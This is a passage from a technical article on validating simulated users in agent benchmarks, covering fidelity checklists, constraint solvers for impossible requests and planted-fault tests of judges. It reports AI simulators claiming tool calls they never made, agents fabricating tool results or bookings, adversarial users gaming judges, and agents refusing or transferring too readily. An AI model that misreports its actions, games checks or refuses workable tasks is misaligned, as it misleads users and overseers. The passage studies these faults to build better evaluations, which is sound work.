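The agent's style also affects how well the simulator follows its goals. The ordinary simulator followed 62.8% of its goals when the agent reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt, because the simulator could then read what it had already tried. Two equally competent agents could therefore face simulated users of very different quality. Developers who discard invalid conversations should report how many they discarded for each agent, or the comparison may not be fair.

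An adversarial simulator's own notes aren't evidence of good faith. The traveller could write "limit: $50" in its notes and follow them faithfully, even if that limit wasn't in its original goal. The judge therefore has to build its own record from the original goal.

### Seven simulators and one agent

Goal tracking uses the same status categories for every task, whereas Jain and Sandhu used a separate checklist for each of UserProxyBench's 375 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted four to eight criteria per task from the user's private instructions, the general rules for simulated users, the user's tools and one sample conversation. Opus had to quote the instruction that justified each criterion, and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the lists. The final lists contained 2,141 criteria. Opus then graded every conversation one criterion at a time, without being told which simulator had produced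 it.

A user's fidelity score is the share of its conversations in which it passes every criterion. This is a strict measure. Tasks average 5.7 criteria, so a user with an independent 97% chance of passing each one would score only 84%.

The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and each simulator played the user once in every task. The cost in the table covers only the simulated user's messages, not the agent or the grading.

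| Simulated user | Cost per conversation | Agent's mean score | User's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 0.784 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 0.796 | 86.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 0.779 | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | $0.018 | 0.737 | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | $0.015 | 0.720 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.014 | 0.644 | 59.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.006 | 0.720 | 75.2% |

Changing only the simulated user moved the agent's mean score by 15.2 points, from 0.644 to 0.796. On retail tasks alone, the gap was 29.8 points. Gaps that large could easily determine which of two agents scores higher if developers tested them with different simulated users.

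More expensive simulators aren't reliably more faithful. Sonnet costs about ten times as much as Gemma 31B and breaks its instructions more often. Jain and Sandhu recommend choosing the cheapest simulator that reaches a required level of fidelity. Running 64 conversations on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 with Gemma 31B and about $3,600 with Gemini, which scores 1.9 points higher.

### Why the agent's score can't replace the check

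Developers can't replace these checks with the agent's results, because the agent can score about the same with simulated users that differ widely in how often they follow their instructions. In the table, the agent scored 0.779 with Qwen3.6-35B and 0.784 with Sonnet, yet Qwen broke its instructions in 39% of conversations and Sonnet in 22%. In the telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with both Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, although Sonnet's fidelity was 47% and GPT-4.1 mini's was 74%.

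Successes with a rule-breaking user were most common in telecom, where they made up 39.7% of all conversations.

Goal deviation affects the score by the 52 points already mentioned. Some of this gap may exist because difficult tasks cause trouble for both the user and the agent, but it's too large to dismiss. Someone evaluating agents with cooperative users could treat a sudden fall in the score as a warning of goal deviation. That warning is useless with an adversarial user, because the developers want it to produce low scores.

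Premature disclosure barely shows up in the score, so finding it requires checking the simulated user. In the median comparison, the agent's pass rate was 3.3 points higher where premature disclosure occurred.

### Telling the agent too much, too soon

One telecom user was supposed to wait for the agent's questions but opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Other users revealed the diagnosis before the agent had investigated the fault, or recited most of their instructions at once.

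Over-disclosure reduced the agent's tool calls, and it also reduced the agent's questions by 0.26 per successful conversation. An agent trained with users who over-disclose might never learn to ask for a booking number, though Jain and Sandhu didn't train an agent to test this.

Avoiding premature disclosure is also a separate skill from staying on goal. Across the seven simulators, scores on the disclosure criteria were almost unrelated to scores on the other criteria (a rank correlation of 0.07). Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B falls from fourth to last. A single total could rank a simulator that discloses too early but invents nothing below one that avoids early disclosure but invents facts, so developers of adversarial users should look at the scores separately.

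Whether early disclosure is a fault depends on the simulated user's instructions. Many real customers start by giving their name and account number, but the fidelity score measures how well the simulated user follows its instructions, not how realistic it is.

A simulated user can even obstruct the agent while following the rule that it should wait to be asked for facts. A traveller given this rule can withhold its price limit, then say yes when the agent proposes the 17:20 for $150, which is over the limit. The agent should have mentioned the price, and if it did, the traveller had no excuse for agreeing. The rule should therefore let the user wait to be asked for a fact, but require it to object when the agent proposes something that breaks a requirement.

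### What the user claims and what the user does

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user has tools for operating a simulated phone. One user, played by Gemma 26B, was supposed to turn off Airplane Mode. It wrote that it was doing so, paused, and reported that it had waited a bit, but it never called the tool, so the phone stayed in Airplane Mode. Another time, the same model reported that a picture message had finally gone through, although the latest test on the phone had failed.

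Both messages are fluent, relevant and in character, and nothing in their wording reveals that they're false. A single lookup in the log of the user's tool calls shows whether the call was made. A judge with access to the same log still has to notice that the call is missing from a long transcript, just after reading a claim that it happened.

Jain and Sandhu used the logs to test their own judge. A program compared the user's tool calls in 658 telecom conversations with the phone changes the task required. In 54 conversations, at least one required change was missing. In 23 of those, the judge had still passed the user on every applicable criterion, and in 20 it had passed the user on a criterion directly about the missing action.

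The checklist flagged at most 31 of the 54 users (57%), and some of those may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as disclosing something too early. The comparison is also imperfect because a missing action could be the agent's fault, if the agent never asked for it, and the published counts don't separate these cases. Adding the log check would change each simulator's telecom fidelity by 1 to 7 points and leave the ranking unchanged.

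The ranking result is more reassuring for choosing among simulators that try to cooperate than for adversarial ones. An adversarial simulator can easily claim to have restarted a phone when it hasn't, which sends the agent after the wrong fault and goes undetected if the judge's verdict assumes the dialogue is true. Real customers also make false claims like this, so a developer may want to keep them as a difficult but valid behaviour. In that case, the developer should include the lie in the hidden goal and make sure the task can be solved despite it.

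The log check only works for simulated users who take actions. A simulated airline customer only talks, so the judge has to compare what the customer says with the hidden goal, or with what the database can confirm.

UserProxyBench's rubric also has weaknesses. The same model wrote and graded the criteria, so a misunderstanding of an instruction could affect both steps. One author did the only human audit, which covered ten tasks and 50 further criteria or judgments. The list of possible faults includes self-contradiction, but none of the 2,141 criteria tests for it. A user who sent turn C would therefore fail only if a criterion covered the departure time.

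### When the goal is a poor yardstick

A goal check can only be as precise as the goal. "Leave after 11:00" is easy to test, but "you'd like something reasonably cheap" leaves the judge to decide whether refusing a $95 flight is acceptable. Because this ambiguity benefits an adversarial user, developers should, before training begins, replace vague wishes with limits and choices that a program or a careful reader could check.

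Rules about personality are especially troublesome. One τ-bench instruction says "you are a private person and reveal little about yourself". The lamp customer in *MIMESIS* who refused to give a name or ZIP code was playing a similar character, and the refusal is perfect if judged by the personality rule alone. The real participant with the same instructions complained but then supplied the details, which suggests that the rule governs how readily the user shares information, and that the user must still provide what the agent needs. Developers should state in the goal that compulsory items take priority over personality.

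Some goals include a change of mind. Mehri and colleagues wrote goals in which the user looks for a cheap swimming pool but switches to a moderately priced one in the west of the city if the cheap one is in the east. The record needs an entry for each pool and the condition for switching, or a correct user will seem to contradict it. The judge must also check that the condition was met before the user switched. Such conditions are hard to judge even with the full instructions, as the low agreement on them in Zheng and colleagues' study showed. The goal for the traveller in turn C has no such condition, so the new departure time is not a planned change of mind.

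The goal may also omit behaviour that developers want to allow. Shim and colleagues' simulated users digress and make extra requests, which a strict judge would record as inventions. It's better to list the permitted additions alongside the goal, and to flag an addition only if the user makes it a condition for accepting something else.

Finally, a user can state every required fact and still deliberately keep the task from being completed. Suppose the traveller has correctly given the booking number, date, cabin, time and price limit, and the agent offers the 13:40 for $95. The traveller asks about legroom, then about the meal, then repeats that the flight has to leave after 11:00, and continues like this until the conversation reaches its maximum length. Coverage is complete and no statement contradicts the goal, which is why StressSim's judge has a separate criterion for users who deliberately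 block progress.

The judge can support that criterion with a count from the record. Once the agent has made an offer that meets the whole goal, the judge counts the turns in which the user neither accepts it nor gives a reason from the goal for declining. One or two such turns are normal, such as a question about legroom and another about the meal. Conversations with real people who had the same goals would show how many to allow before flagging the user.

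## Can the user's request be satisfied at all?

A judge that compares turn D with the hidden goal can detect the problem only after the agent offers the 13:40 flight and the traveller refuses it. A program with access to the airline's flights can detect it as soon as the traveller sends D, because no flight on 12 June leaves after 11:00 and costs at most $50 extra. This satisfiability check searches for an option or sequence of actions that meets every demand the user has not withdrawn. It doesn't flag demands that depart from the hidden goal but can still be met, such as a request for the 08:10 flight, so developers also need to track the goal.

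### Four kinds of impossible request

| Why the request is impossible | Airline example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The demands contradict each other | Leave after 11:00 and before 09:00 | The user's statements |
| Nothing in the database meets them all | Leave after 11:00 for at most $50 extra | The statements and the list of flights |
| The policy or the tools rule it out | Refund a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable | The policy and the tool definitions |
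| The user withholds something the agent needs | Change a booking without ever giving its number | A record of what the agent knows |

When the user withholds information, a suitable option exists but the agent can't identify it. A checker can detect some of these cases by counting the options that fit what the user has said. If the traveller gives the date, cabin and departure time but no price limit, both the 13:40 and the 17:20 fit, and only the 13:40 matches the expected database. The agent should then ask about price, and the traveller is at fault only if they refuse to answer.

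Shim and colleagues guard against such omissions by making their simulated user give any missing details first if it tries to end the conversation early.

### How the check works

The check has five steps:

1. A language model translates each of the user's demands into a formal constraint, such as "departure > 11:00", and records which turn it came from.
2. The checker adds the new constraint to those already standing, along with the relevant policy rules and database entries.
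3. If the user has withdrawn or replaced a demand, the checker removes the old constraint.
4. A solver, which is a program that searches for values meeting every constraint, returns a solution, reports that none exists, or gives up when it runs out of time.
5. If no solution exists, the checker reduces the constraints to a small set that still conflict.

For a single flight, the constraints c₁ to cₙ are satisfiable if the list of flights F contains at least one flight that meets them all:

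there is an f in F such that c₁(f) and c₂(f) and … and cₙ(f)

Applied to turn D, the check gives these results:

| Constraints | Flights on 12 June that fit |
|---|---|
| Economy | 08:10, 13:40, 17:20 |
| Economy, after 11:00 | 13:40, 17:20 |
| Economy, at most $50 extra | 08:10 |
| Economy, after 11:00, at most $50 extra | None |

The departure time and the price limit can each be satisfied alone, but not together. To find this conflict, the checker removes one constraint at a time. If the rest still have no solution, it leaves that constraint out for good. Otherwise it puts the constraint back.

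Suppose every business-class seat costs more than $50 extra. Removing "economy" doesn't resolve the conflict, so the checker leaves that constraint out. Removing "after 11:00" makes the 08:10 possible, and removing the price limit makes the 13:40 possible, so the checker puts both back. These two constraints form a minimal conflict, because dropping either one resolves it. If the constraints conflict in several ways, the order of removal determines which conflict the checker finds, and it may not be the smallest.

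The checker needs the hidden goal to tell which of the conflicting demands is wrong. The goal contains the 11:00 limit but not the $50 one.

Turn C has the constraints "departure > 11:00" and "departure < 09:00". No time of day meets both, so the checker can catch C even without access to the flight database.

An ordinary database search is enough to check a request for a single flight. A solver is more useful when choices depend on each other, for example when a traveller wants outbound and return flights at least three days apart, with one budget covering both.

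### When to drop an old demand

The result depends heavily on when the checker removes a constraint. A checker that treats every new departure time as a replacement for the old one will never detect the contradiction in C, while one that never removes a constraint will flag every customer who changes their mind.

A reasonable rule is to drop a demand when the user explicitly withdraws it ("Actually, before 09:00 would be better") or accepts an offer that breaks it. A traveller who sets a $50 limit and then takes the 13:40 for $95 has dropped the limit. The checker should therefore record the conflict in D immediately, but flag the turn as invalid only if the traveller keeps to the limit after the agent explains that nothing fits.

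### How accurate are these checks?

Researchers have tested the main parts of this method, but none of the tests involved adversarial users. In *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, Labruna and Magnini (2024) applied a constraint solver to 131 restaurant conversations from MultiWOZ. They blanked out details such as the area, type of food and number of restaurants, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fill them in from a small database. The model's accuracy was 0.15 when measured against the solver's solutions.

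In one example, the user wants cheap Spanish food and the database contains one such restaurant. The assistant claims there are three Spanish restaurants when there are two, and offers a Lebanese one. The solver detects both errors, but the user has done nothing wrong. A check on users should therefore exclude the assistant's claims from the constraints, or it will attribute the assistant's mistakes to the user.

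The solver found no solution for 56 of the 131 conversations. This is probably because Labruna and Magnini gave each conversation a database of at most nine restaurants, most of them chosen at random, which could easily include too few matches for a conversation that mentions several. A checker for simulated users has to search the same database as the agent.

*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, July 2026), a follow-up, tested how well the method separates consistent conversations from inconsistent ones. It used 108 pairs, each a MultiWOZ conversation and a database, and altered details in half of the pairs to create conflicts. Using MultiWOZ's existing annotations, the solver classified 91.6% of the pairs correctly. Checking each turn separately reduced this to 79.0%, because some conflicts appear only across turns.

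When GPT-4o extracted the details instead, accuracy fell to 75.9%. It made 26 errors in 108 conversations, compared with 9 using the annotations, so extraction caused most of the errors. The 91.6% accuracy with annotations may also be optimistic, because the researchers used the solver to help find and remove the roughly 10% of original conversations that were already inconsistent.

An accuracy of 75.9% would be too low for filtering training conversations. If the method were equally accurate on valid and invalid conversations and only 2% were invalid, only 6% of the conversations it flagged would be invalid. The method would also need new rules for the airline example, because its six types of constraint cover matching values and numbers of restaurants, but not limits such as "after 11:00" or "at most $50".

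Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (April 2026) tested the turn-by-turn version in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, and asked language models several related questions about each. Their system translated each answer into a logical statement, added it to the earlier ones and ran a solver. If the statements conflicted, the solver returned a conflicting subset and the model revised its answers.

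For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with no contradiction rose from 56% to 88% with the check alone and to 94% with revisions. Across five models, the check increased running time by 26% to 33%. A model might answer that two meetings can overlap and later that overlapping meetings never exceed the room's capacity, even though these two together would exceed it. As in turn D, each statement looks reasonable on its own, and the contradiction appears only when the checker combines both with the facts of the case.

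The system translated 91% to 95% of answers correctly, depending on the subject. If each translation has an independent 93% chance of being correct, the chance that all eight constraints in a conversation are translated correctly is 56%. Not every error changes the verdict, however.

When translation failed, the system recorded the answer as "unknown" and added no constraint. This is cautious when checking a model's answers but lenient when checking a user. If the translator drops "at most $50" from turn D, the traveller's remaining demands can all be met, so D passes.

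### What should "unknown" mean?

A language model can also judge satisfiability directly. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (Chen, Babikian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 340 sets of written requirements for text such as email addresses and bank account numbers. One set requires an email address that contains exactly one "@", has no full stop after the "@" and ends with a full stop. An address can meet any two of these requirements, but not all three.

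The model outputs either a text meant to meet the requirements or a claim that no such text exists. A Python program tests the text, and a solver tests claims of impossibility. If a test fails, the model receives an explanation of the failure and tries again. After five failed attempts, the system returns "unknown" along with its best guess.

On its own, GPT-4o identified 28 of the 57 impossible sets and wrongly flagged three possible ones. With hand-written tests and explanations, it identified 53 and wrongly flagged two. Performance was lower when language models, rather than people, wrote the tests. Large models wrote reliable Python programs, but more than a tenth of their solver specifications contained errors. Chen and colleagues warn that the model and its test can both give the same wrong answer.

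One example is enough to prove that a request can be satisfied, so a checker should have to give one before it passes a turn. If the user wants to book a flight, the checker should name a flight that meets the request. Proving that a request is impossible requires ruling out every option. A short program can do this for flights because an airline has a finite list of them, but it is harder for text because there are infinitely many possible strings.

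There can still be too many long sequences of bookings and cancellations to search, so some answers will be "unknown". Chen and colleagues' solver timed out after five seconds on 56 of their 340 sets, and manual inspection showed that 53 of those were possible. Treating "unknown" as impossible would have been wrong in 95% of those cases. But always counting "unknown" as a pass would reward an adversarial simulator for making its demands complicated. Developers can run the solver for longer on these conversations and exclude any that remain undecided from training.

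### Tasks that come with a solution

Developers can avoid some of this work by creating each task together with a solution. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), language models generated more than 20,000 such tasks in eight fields, including travel, retail and finance. One model writes a company policy and turns its rules into database triggers, small programs that run automatically when the data changes. A trigger can reject a forbidden change and report which rule it breaks.

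Two models then explore the database together. One plays a client with a goal, and the other acts as a consultant who can read the policy and use the tools. The state of the database when they finish becomes the expected final state. Since they reached it by carrying out real actions, at least one sequence of actions leads there.

This guarantee depends on the triggers matching the written policy. If a trigger omits a rule, the stored solution could break the policy, and an agent that correctly refused would score 0. Zeng and colleagues have another model compare the triggers with the policy to reduce this risk. The task description could also cause errors, because a model writes it after removing technical details and could leave out a fact the agent needs.

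The guarantee also covers only the original task, and an adversarial simulated user can add demands later. The checker can first quickly test the stored solution against the new demands. If the solution meets all the user's demands, the request is possible and the checker can stop. In the airline example, the stored solution is the 13:40 in economy for $95. This exceeds the $50 limit in turn D, so the checker has to search the other flights.

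### Can a strong agent test whether a task is possible?

Another option is to have a strong reference agent attempt the task several times. If it succeeds once without breaking the policy, the demands in that conversation could be met. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that the demands are impossible. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Getting that below 5% takes 29 attempts.

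The bug-planting game in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* gives the solver about eight attempts at each bug. A bug that the solver fixes in 10% of attempts would still go unfixed 43% of the time, and the planter would lose reward for a valid bug.

This matters most for adversarial users because they are supposed to find difficult tasks. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, one is impossible and the reference agent solves each of ten others only 10% of the time. After 20 attempts at each conversation, the agent will have failed every time on the impossible one and, on average, on 1.2 of the difficult ones. More than half of the conversations that appear impossible would be valid. More attempts won't help if the agent fails for the same reason every time, such as misreading a policy rule.

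Even recent models can be poor reference agents. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed only 19.4% of τ-bench's original tasks when it first had to decide whether each one was feasible.

The simulated user may also behave differently in each attempt. Developers can avoid this by giving the reference agent all the user's demands and the necessary facts at the start. This tests whether the demands can be met, but it hides failures caused by withheld information, which developers must check for separately.

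### Requests that are rightly impossible

Real customers ask for impossible things, and agents need to handle those requests. Cheng and colleagues created 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible by removing the tools that three models all used when they succeeded. Reviewers checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 94% were impossible. The rest presumably had another solution that none of the three models had used.

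An agent passed an impossible task by stopping, but the nine models tested continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases on average. On the τ-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued in 99.1%. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), agents that continued with impossible tasks invented buttons, filled in the wrong fields, skipped steps or reported success too early. A developer who discarded every impossible request would miss these weaknesses.

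Shim and colleagues designed one of their non-collaborative users to ask for things the agent can't provide. A language model reads the customer's goal and the descriptions of the agent's tools, then adds three requests that the tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat on a train.

Success rates on MultiWOZ fell from 77.8% to 62.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and from 92.7% to 89.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some agents reread the same tool documentation until they ran out of steps, while Qwen3-235B more often made up results for tools it hadn't called.

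Training on difficult simulated customers helps a model handle requests it cannot satisfy. A small Qwen model trained only with cooperative customers succeeded in 91.6% of conversations with cooperative customers, but only 61.2% of those in which customers asked for something unavailable. Training with a mixture of all four difficult behaviours raised success on unavailable requests to 85.7%. A filter that removed every impossible request would have removed useful training examples.

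When refusal is the correct outcome, the task must score it as a success. The score in turn D is wrong because it still assumes a limit of $120. Once the traveller insists on $50, each of these outcomes needs a different score:

| What the agent does | Original score | Fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that nothing fits, offers the 13:40 and leaves the booking alone when the traveller declines | 0 | 1 |
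| Claims to have booked a $50 flight but changes nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Books the 13:40 for $95 without the traveller's agreement | 1 | 0 |

The original score penalizes the honest agent and rewards the one that overrides the customer, so an agent trained on conversations like this could learn to ignore what customers tell it. Correcting the score fixes this and also removes the simulated user's reward for sending D.

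The corrected score can't depend on the database alone, because the honest agent and the one that invents a booking both leave it unchanged. A judge or a program also has to check what the agent told the customer. The same problem affects the window-seat request, where an agent that falsely promises the seat can still receive full marks for the train booking.

Scoring refusals as successes also creates an incentive to refuse too often. Shim and colleagues excluded eight τ-bench tasks whose correct outcome was a transfer to a human, because agents facing difficult users transferred them far too readily and would have passed these tasks by accident. Developers can keep such tasks if they pair each one with a similar task that the agent can complete, as Cheng and colleagues do. In their τ-bench results, GPT-OSS-120B was the best at stopping on impossible tasks but completed only 12.1% of the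 original tasks, the fewest of any model, so it may have stopped too readily.

### How impossible requests can slip through

A simulated user can avoid the solver by being vague. If the traveller wants a flight after 11:00 that is "reasonably cheap", the translator has to guess a price limit or ignore the phrase. A guess of $50 would make a valid request look impossible, and ignoring the phrase would let the traveller reject every offer. It's better to add a constraint each time the user declines an offer. If the traveller turns down the $95 flight at 13:40 as too expensive, the limit must be below $95. The only cheaper flight leaves at 08:10, which is too early, so no flight meets both constraints.

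Simulated users can also exploit translation errors. "I can't do more than fifty" could mean $50 extra or $50 in total. A traveller can also spread a limit over two turns, first offering to pay half of what a friend paid and later mentioning that the friend paid $100. If the translator misses such phrasing and the agent then fails, training will reinforce that phrasing. Two different models can translate each turn independently, and a person can review the cases where they disagree. This won't catch errors that both models make.

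An agent's actions can also make a possible request impossible. Suppose the airline allows only one change per booking, and the traveller holds a business-class ticket for 10 June. A single change could move the booking to economy on the 13:40 flight on 12 June. The traveller first asks only to switch to economy, and the agent makes that change. When the traveller then asks to change the date, the policy forbids it. A checker that uses the original database will wrongly report that the request is still possible.

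The checker should therefore save the database after each agent action and test whether the full goal is still achievable. The first action that makes it unachievable shows where the conversation went wrong, but not who was responsible. StressSim's users often held back later goals in a similar way. A careful agent that knew about the one-change rule would have asked whether the traveller needed anything else. If the agent asked and the traveller said no, the later request is invalid.

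## How can one test whether a check detects bad simulated users?

Labelled examples of invalid turns are slow to collect. If 2% of a simulator's conversations are invalid, people have to read about 5,000 to find 100 of them. Developers can get examples faster by creating the faults themselves. They generate pairs of conversations from the same goal, one with a normal simulated user and one with a deliberately faulty one, and see whether the check gives the second conversation a lower score.

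*Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) used this method on automatic scores for machine-written text. Deleting small words like "the" and "of" makes a sentence less fluent, so any score that measures fluency should drop. The paper describes 34 such changes across six writing tasks.

Planted faults measure a check's recall, but measuring its false alarms also requires harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates both. Some of its edits reverse a text's meaning, which should change the judge's verdict, and others only reformat, paraphrase or lengthen the text, which shouldn't.

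A planted fault may also fail to take effect, for example if the simulated user does not follow the faulty instruction. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) looks for such failures in a test of question answering. It puts a false fact into the passages that a model answers from, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is told what was changed, checks whether the answer repeats the false fact. The judges under test receive only the question, the answer and the original passages.

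### The paired win rate

The paired win rate is the share of pairs in which the normal conversation scores higher, with half credit for ties. Suppose a check scores five pairs:

| Pair | Normal user | Faulty user | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | ½ |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

The win rate is 3.5 / 5, or 0.70. A check that gives random results gets 0.50 on average, and one that rates faulty users as better more often than not gets less.

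For a check that only passes or fails conversations, the win rate follows from recall and the false-positive rate:

win rate = 0.5 + (recall − false-positive rate) / 2

A check with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate therefore has a win rate of 0.85. A win rate of 0.60 means the check flags faulty conversations only 20 percentage points more often than normal ones.

### Ten planted faults

Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Arena, a company that ranks AI models, applied this method to simulated users in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps, games or designs. The median session had 7 user turns in an easier set and 26 in a harder one.

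For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of the real user's goal, constraints, preferences, style and conditions for stopping. This profile served as the hidden goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then played the user with a new agent, starting from the real opening message and files, for up to 30 turns. To create the faulty version, the researchers changed the profile, the instructions or the turn limit and ran the session again with a fresh copy of the same agent.

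They compared their own new suite of measures with three adapted from earlier work:

- Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, have a judge compare the simulated user's writing and behaviour with a real user's, guess which of two conversations is real, and rate the agent from 1 to 10.
- Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, have a judge check whether each message fits the user's profile, goal and knowledge.
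- Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measure how many of the real user's requests the simulated user makes, how well it keeps to their scope, and how often it corrects the agent.

The new suite has three main measures for single conversations, which cover the user's goal, constraints and persona. The last column of the table gives the highest of their three win rates on individual pairs.

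| Planted fault | What the faulty user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | New suite, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped goal | Pursues a plausible but different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed | 0.67 |
| Removed constraints | Forgets requirements not in the opening message | Missed | Missed | Detected | 0.60 |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts faulty work and moves on | Detected | Missed | Missed | 0.63 |
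| Early stopping | Leaves after about half the real user's turns | Missed | Missed | Detected | 0.56 |
| Changed persona | Writes in a contrasting style | Detected | Missed | Detected | 0.70 |
| Switched language | Changes language after the opening message | Detected | Detected | Missed | 0.75 |
| Debugging for the agent | Diagnoses problems and proposes fixes | Detected | Detected | Detected | 0.68 |
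| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Detected | Detected | Detected | 0.53 |
| Agent favouritism | Excuses one agent's mistakes | Missed | Missed | Missed | 0.54 |
| Inherited grudge | Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | Detected | Detected | Detected | 0.55 |

A suite detects a fault if the 95% interval for the drop in at least one of its measures lies entirely above zero. Of the ten faults, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six, and VISTA detected five. The new suite detected all ten, although it caught favouritism only by comparing rankings of agents.

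Many of the new suite's win rates are still low. For example, its goal judge had a win rate of 0.63 for users with swapped goals. Because the judge gives a pass-or-fail verdict, this means it flagged those users only 26 percentage points more often than normal ones.

One reason may be that the normal users weren't faultless. In one unmodified replay, the agent said it couldn't build a calling app, and the simulated user asked for a calculator, which the real user never wanted. If a judge correctly flags that conversation, the flag counts as a false positive. The researchers also don't report how often the simulator obeyed the faulty instructions.

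Human raters found the pairs hard too. They identified the faulty user in 56% of pairs, with "unsure" counted as half correct, and two raters gave the same answer only 51% of the time. They scored 68% even when the planted fault was a switch of language, which suggests that some planted faults were invisible or that the raters didn't regard them as faults.

### Why approving broken work raised the scores

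When the researchers combined each older suite's measures into one score, all three scores usually ranked users who approved broken work above the normal user. The normal user's win rate was 0.34 with SimulatorArena, 0.37 with VISTA and 0.29 with SWE-Together.

In SimulatorArena, the judge rates the agent from the conversation. A satisfied user makes the agent look better, and the rating rose by about one point out of ten. SWE-Together counts corrections and treats fewer as better, and users who approved everything made about seven fewer per conversation. VISTA's judge checks whether messages are consistent with the user's profile, not whether the agent has earned the praise, and a user who writes "great, next" says little that could conflict with a profile.

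Part of this result comes from how the researchers adapted the measures. Wu and colleagues count corrections to compare agents, not users. Their best agent needed 1.38 corrections per session and their worst needed 2.17. They measure the simulator's faithfulness separately. Dou and colleagues check whether ratings from simulated conversations match people's ratings, so a higher rating isn't better in itself. Using these figures to score users rewards politeness, and anyone who reuses an agent metric to filter simulated users could make the same mistake.

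SimulatorArena still counts as detecting this fault because its score for writing style fell slightly. That score would not detect a simulated user who approved broken work while writing in the right style.

The new suite has a similar weakness. One of its measures compares how often real and simulated users react negatively after an agent's error. It scored the normal users above users who approve broken work in only 12% of comparisons, even though it should be ideal for catching that fault. A different measure, based on the mix of things users do, detected it.

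### Single conversations and whole populations

That second measure compares whole populations. A judge sorts user turns into categories such as reporting a bug, refining the work or telling the agent to proceed. The score is the overlap between the simulated and real proportions, found by adding the smaller of the two in each category. If real users refine in 50% of turns, report bugs in 30% and say "proceed" in 20%, and simulated users refine in 40%, report bugs in 10% and say "proceed" in 50%, the overlap is 40 + 10 + 20 = 70 out of 100.

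The researchers drew groups of 100 normal and 100 faulty sessions 200 times and counted how often the normal group scored higher. Grouping makes weak signals much clearer. For swapped goals, averaging the new suite's trace-level measures, which score one conversation at a time, gave a win rate of 0.70 on single pairs and 1.00 on groups of 100.

Scores on population-level measures can improve when one fault offsets another. The normal simulator wrote more turns than real users did, so stopping early brought session lengths closer to the real ones. As a result, simulated users that stopped early scored better than normal simulated users on the mix of actions in every draw.

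A simulator can imitate a population of users realistically while playing individual users badly. In a test of six simulators on 351 real sessions, MIMESIS-9B scored 82 out of 100 for population-level fidelity, and a simulator built on Terra scored 73. On individual users' goals, constraints and personas, MIMESIS-9B scored 61 and the Terra simulator scored 84. Trace-level checks matter most for an adversarial simulator, because its reward depends on what happens in each conversation.

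### How many good samples survive a filter?

A check can score faulty users slightly lower on average and still be a poor filter. To test filtering, the researchers set a threshold that only 5% of the faulty samples passed and measured what share of the good samples also passed. If the score didn't distinguish good samples from faulty ones, that share would be 5%.

| Test | New suite | Best older measure |
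|---|---|---|
| Agent favouritism, every replay faulty | 98% | 10% |
| Agent favouritism, half the replays faulty | 32% | 7% |
| Approval of broken work, every replay faulty | 100% | 26% |
| Approval of broken work, half the replays faulty | 1% | 17% |
| Persona score, real users against faulty ones | 68% | 28% |
| Persona score, normal simulated users against faulty ones | 10% | 6% |

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* gives the 98%, 100% and 68% as its main results. The first two are for groups of conversations and hold only when every replay in the faulty groups is faulty. When half the replays in those groups are faulty, the measure that kept 100% of good groups keeps 1%, because the mixed groups usually score higher than the good ones.

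The normal simulator may complain more than real users do. Suppose real users approve the work in 40% of turns, the normal simulator in 20% and the faulty one in 90%. An equal mixture of the two simulators approves in 55%, which is closer to the real rate than the normal simulator is. Faults would probably spread gradually in a training run, so the approval rate could move closer to that of real users at first while the simulator got worse.

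The 68% figure comes from single conversations and combines five of the faults. It compares real people with faulty simulated users, so any sign that the user is a language model helps a check tell the two apart. Developers filtering a simulator's output need to separate good simulated users from bad ones, and on that task the persona score keeps only 10% of the good ones.

### How much does ten out of ten prove?

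The detection rule is generous because a suite succeeds if any one of its measures drops. Each measure has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to drop when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false detection per fault is therefore about 7% with three independent measures, as in VISTA, and about 18% with the new suite's eight main measures.

A detected drop can also be tiny. SWE-Together counts as detecting removed constraints because its coverage score fell by 0.018 (interval 0.001 to 0.035). The win rate was 0.52, only slightly better than guessing.

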